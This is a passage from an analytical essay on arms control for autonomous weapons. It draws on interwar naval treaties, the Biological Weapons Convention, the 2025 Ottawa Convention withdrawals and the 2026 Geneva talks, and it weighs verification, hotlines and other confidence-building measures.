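The other powers had prepared for this. The 1930 treaty allowed a member to exceed its limits if a country not bound by the treaty built ships that threatened the member's security, and the other members could then build more in proportion. Britain, France and the United States included similar clauses in a new treaty in March 1936. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, or 16 if Japan or Italy had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937. Japan refused, and the Americans gave their next battleships 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns and kept them because it could not wait for new ones. In 1938, after Japan refused to say whether it was building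 ships above the treaty's 35,000-ton limit, the three countries raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had already started building the *Yamato*, which was about 64,000 tons.

These clauses let three countries respond to a rival in steps without giving up every limit at once. But they had to guess what the rival was building, and they underestimated it. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the Washington treaty didn't provide for verification because states assumed they could see large ships being built. Japan, however, hid the construction of the *Yamato*'s sister ship behind curtains of rope.

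Japan gained little by leaving the naval treaties, because they had limited its stronger rival, the United States. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the American navy by about 70%, far more than Japan could match.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. Both countries then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The following year the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

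Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no biological weapons programme. The FBI may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that it had fed Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret American programme.

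This looks like premise 1, in which a state drops a restraint because it falsely believes its rival has done so. But a belief in American cheating could have kept Soviet scientists at work without being the reason their leaders hired them. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and its leaders may have wanted to continue regardless of what the Americans did.

The convention did little to correct such a belief. It allows defensive research, which uses the same microbes and much of the same equipment as weapons research, and it does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Diplomats later spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

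The American response to Soviet cheating is evidence against the reciprocal argument. American officials publicly voiced their suspicions after the Sverdlovsk leak, yet the United States did not revive its own biological weapons program. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and had already decided that biological weapons added little. Premise 2, that restraint reduces military effectiveness, was therefore mostly false in this case.

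### Mines on Russia's borders

A landmine is a very simple autonomous weapon. Zachary Kallenborn, in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, explains that the sensitivity of its pressure sensor determines whether a child's hands can set it off or only a tank can. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, the kind that people set off. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

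On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the convention. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland announced on 1 April that it would leave too. Its prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said there was no immediate military threat but that Finland had to prepare for a more dangerous Europe. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state notifies the United Nations.

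| State | Notified the UN | Left the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

These withdrawals are the clearest recent case of states dropping a restraint that an adversary never accepted. All five states had joined between 2003 and 2012, knowing that Russia was outside the treaty, and for years they thought this was safe. Russia's policy on mines did not change when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but its neighbours had to reconsider what would happen if it invaded them. In the delegation game, the chance that the rival was unrestrained had always been 100%, but the expected harm from being the only restrained side rose.

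Critics answered that states wrote the convention for dangerous times, and that a rule states drop when they feel threatened protects nobody. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that anti-personnel mines have limited military value and devastating effects on civilians. Civilians made up 84% of the people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants of war in 2023, according to *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly count by campaigners. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the convention. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision and warned that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again.

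The critics' argument about civilians is stronger than their argument about military value. Russian minefields badly slowed Ukraine's offensive in 2023, although many of the mines were anti-vehicle mines, which the convention allows. Norway's decision to stay in the convention shows that fear of Russia does not force every neighbour to leave, but Norway's border with Russia is short and remote, while Finland's is about 1,340 kilometres long.

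A state can leave the convention without using mines recklessly. Estonia said it had no plans to stockpile or use them, and Finland said it would not lay them in peacetime. Both governments wanted the option in case of war, perhaps because the convention makes leaving harder once a war begins. If a state is fighting when its six months' notice ends, it remains bound until the fighting stops. Ukraine faced this rule in 2025 and told the UN in July that it was suspending the convention instead. Several members objected that the convention does not allow suspension. The rule is meant to stop desperate states from leaving, but it may encourage frightened states to leave before a war starts, and it may not restrain desperate ones.

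### When limits have held

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a limit on weapons needs to be both desirable and feasible. States find a limit more desirable if the weapon is not very useful or seems especially horrible. A limit is more feasible if it draws a clear line, armies can follow it in practice, each side can see whether the other complies, and few states need to agree.

The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has worked so far, partly because armies may still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily. The medieval popes' ban on using crossbows against Christians failed because crossbows won battles. Japan all but gave up guns after 1603, when one ruler had defeated his rivals at home, and did without them for about 250 years. Giving up an effective weapon was easy while no armed rival was nearby. Then in 1853 American warships arrived with guns that fired 64-pound shot,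 while Japan's old coastal cannon fired shot of six to eight pounds.

Scharre and Lamberth think it makes little difference whether a limit is legally binding. States have broken binding treaties in war, while the superpowers held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement. The two writers think fear of retaliation in kind, or sometimes a state's own sense of what is proper, does more to restrain armies in wartime.

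Judged by their main conditions, human control of weapons looks harder to protect than any of the restraints that broke down.

| Condition | Battleships | Biological weapons | Anti-personnel mines | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States can do without the option | Admirals thought not | Yes, if they have nuclear weapons | Disputed | Less easily as jamming increases |
| The line is clear | Yes, in tons and inches | Blurred by defensive research | Yes | No agreed meaning |
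| Others can see compliance | Mostly | No | Partly, through stockpile reports | Barely |
| Few states need to agree | Yes | No | No | No, because drones are cheap |

These conditions are a rough guide. Scharre and Lamberth chose and judged the historical cases themselves, and they explain exceptions by pointing to other conditions. For example, they say that complicated rules usually fail, but that American-Soviet nuclear treaties worked despite complicated rules because only two countries had to agree. In 2022, they also counted the mine ban as largely successful and said complete bans are easier to keep than partial ones. Three years later, five countries left the mine ban, which is a complete ban, because they feared invasion.

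Verification may be the hardest condition to meet, because software is easy to change after an inspection. Scharre and Lamberth consider three ways around this. States could ban something visible, such as all small armed drones, however they are controlled. They could also regulate how a machine behaves around other forces, or restrict the chips it needs. But neither army in Ukraine would give up small drones, and the computers in Russia's self-targeting drones are cheap, so chips would be hard to restrict. Nuclear inspectors had an easier job because they could take measurements that have no equivalent for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that they could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring its neutrons.

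Even an imperfect inspection might reassure a state, though a more vulnerable state would need a better one. Suppose a state thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival has delegated. In the first version of the delegation game, it keeps human approval if that chance is below one in three. A clean inspection brings the chance below that level if inspectors would catch more than 25% of violations. The more vulnerable state needs the chance to be below one in seven, so inspectors would have to catch more than 75%. These figures assume that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that the rival doesn't change its software after the inspection.

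### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. They hold a review conference every five years, and in 2021 they agreed only to ten more days of talks the following year. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for that outcome.

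Expectations were higher before the next conference. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons on 5 September 2026. On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and decides by majority vote, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on rules. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that 163 states voted in favour and nine abstained, including China. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

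Support in the committee has hardly changed since 2023, when 164 states backed its first resolution on these weapons, but the opponents have changed. According to United Nations records, India voted against that resolution, and it was not among the five opponents in 2026. The United States moved the other way. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) lists it among the first resolution's supporters, but by November 2025 it was opposing two other resolutions on military AI, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A new American administration had taken office in between, which is a simpler explanation for the change than a discovery about Russian or Chinese weapons.

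When the review conference opened on 16 November 2026, Russia immediately blocked the agenda, as any one member can under the consensus rule. It demanded that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported Russia, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia wanted to stop the European Union, an observer, from denouncing the war in Ukraine.

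Governments disagreed about the timetable and whether the rules should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted to negotiate binding rules within a year. The chair proposed two years of talks on a binding protocol. The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, while Britain, France and Germany wanted negotiations that left the legal status open, according to Cyprus Mail's *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026). Early on 21 November the members agreed to the chair's two-year timetable but dropped his commitment to binding law. An expert group will develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding.

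Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. Both could be right, because the members agreed to write something, but any one of them can still stop it from becoming law.

The opponents mostly gave legal reasons. Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* quotes a Russian foreign ministry official, Konstantin Vorontsov, as saying that existing international law fully covers these weapons and needs no updating. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the ministry's Diplomatic Academy, added that Moscow did not want new limits to apply to existing highly automated systems. He said that the United States prefers to apply existing law through testing, legal reviews and procedures, and that Israel thinks a weapon's legality depends on both its autonomy and how people use it. Both countries share Russia's view that the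 technology could make attacks more accurate. The ICRC replies that existing law does not deal well enough with weapons whose effects are hard to predict and limit.

None of these arguments depends on a rival cheating. A government that wanted autonomous weapons whatever its rivals did could make the same arguments. Kallenborn still thinks fear lies behind such debates, because supporters of a treaty fear what the weapons will do and opponents fear facing an enemy who has them when they do not. That is plausible, but the opponents' statements in Geneva are not evidence for it. China is harder to interpret, because it says it favours a binding treaty "when conditions have matured", which commits it to nothing while other powers keep building autonomous weapons.

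Campaigners have suggested avoiding the consensus rule by negotiating through the General Assembly or in an independent process like the one that produced the mine ban. A majority could then write stricter rules, though probably without the United States, Russia or Israel. The 163 votes overstate support for such a treaty because they were for negotiating rules, not for any particular text. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 states wanted binding rules soon.

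If Russia stayed out of a treaty, its neighbours would be following a rule that Russia had never accepted, as they did under the mine ban. If Russia joined but nobody could inspect its drones, the treaty would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention. Either treaty might still restrain the many states that do not expect to fight Russia.

A narrower treaty might be easier to agree on. Kallenborn suggests covering only weapons that use machine learning to attack people, or setting stricter rules for riskier weapons, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for riskier chemicals. Navies could keep their automatic defences against missiles, which would answer part of Russia's objection. But a drone that targets vehicles may need only new software to target people, so states might still doubt that their adversaries were following the rule.

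### Smaller steps

Governments can also try to reduce fear without limiting weapons. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish arms limits from confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. They cite a 2020 proposal by Horowitz and colleagues that leading AI countries use such measures for military AI.

The simplest measure is a hotline for incidents. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. If two swarms fought over a border for 90 seconds, one government could use a hotline to quickly tell the other that nobody had ordered the attack. The second government might then be less inclined to see the clash as the start of a war or to put its remaining drones on automatic. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so the caller would need to offer proof, such as the drones'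 records, or pull forces back. The other side might also not answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

Rules of behaviour would help prevent incidents. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, for example by aiming guns at them. Scharre and Lamberth suggest similar rules for how autonomous vessels should act near other ships and how armed machines should signal that they are about to escalate. A captain who saw a drone boat turn away at the agreed distance would have less reason to fear it, though he couldn't be sure it would do so again, because a software update could change its behaviour.

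Governments could also keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas. If each side kept its unsupervised drones 20 kilometres back from a border, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would need 24 minutes to reach the other side's drones. Officers would have time to check an alarm, and a surprise attack would be harder, so both sides would have less reason to automate their return fire. The rule is also easier to check than a software setting if each drone carries a visible mark or radio signal showing whether it can attack by itself. But an attacker could fake the mark or signal, and a state expecting war would be reluctant to reveal where its best weapons were.

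Areas where autonomous weapons are *allowed* carry a different risk. In 1907 states agreed that a drifting naval mine must become harmless within an hour of its owner losing control, and that they would announce dangerous waters "as soon as military exigencies permit". The one-hour limit was sensible for an early autonomous weapon, but the wording on announcements let a navy delay its warning for as long as secrecy was useful. A state can also use such an announcement as an excuse to attack anyone in the area, as Germany did in the waters around Britain in 1915.

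Shared testing standards would address the fear that a rival is rushing untested weapons into service. An army that believed its rival was also finishing its trials would worry less about the time its own trials took. There is a precedent for helping an enemy with safety. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, publicly described American devices to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar ones. This resembled Schelling's idea of buying a padlock for an untrustworthy partner. But a standard that makes a rival's drones more reliable also makes them more dangerous in war. And an army that gains a lot by fielding weapons early will skip the trials anyway.

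A state can make a unilateral pledge without any other state's consent. In 2023 the United States issued a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and more than 50 states endorsed it, though Russia and China did not. A pledge gives officers a rule to train by and may reassure governments that are already inclined to trust. But a pledge that an aggressor could make without giving anything up is not the kind of reassurance Kydd had in mind. Even Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, which went well beyond a pledge, did not convince Alibek and his colleagues.

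A government could make its pledge more convincing by buying drones whose hardware cannot fire without an operator's signal. Such drones would be useless under heavy jamming, so an aggressor would be reluctant to buy them, which would give a rival some reason to believe the pledge. A state that expected to be invaded would probably avoid them too, for the same reason.
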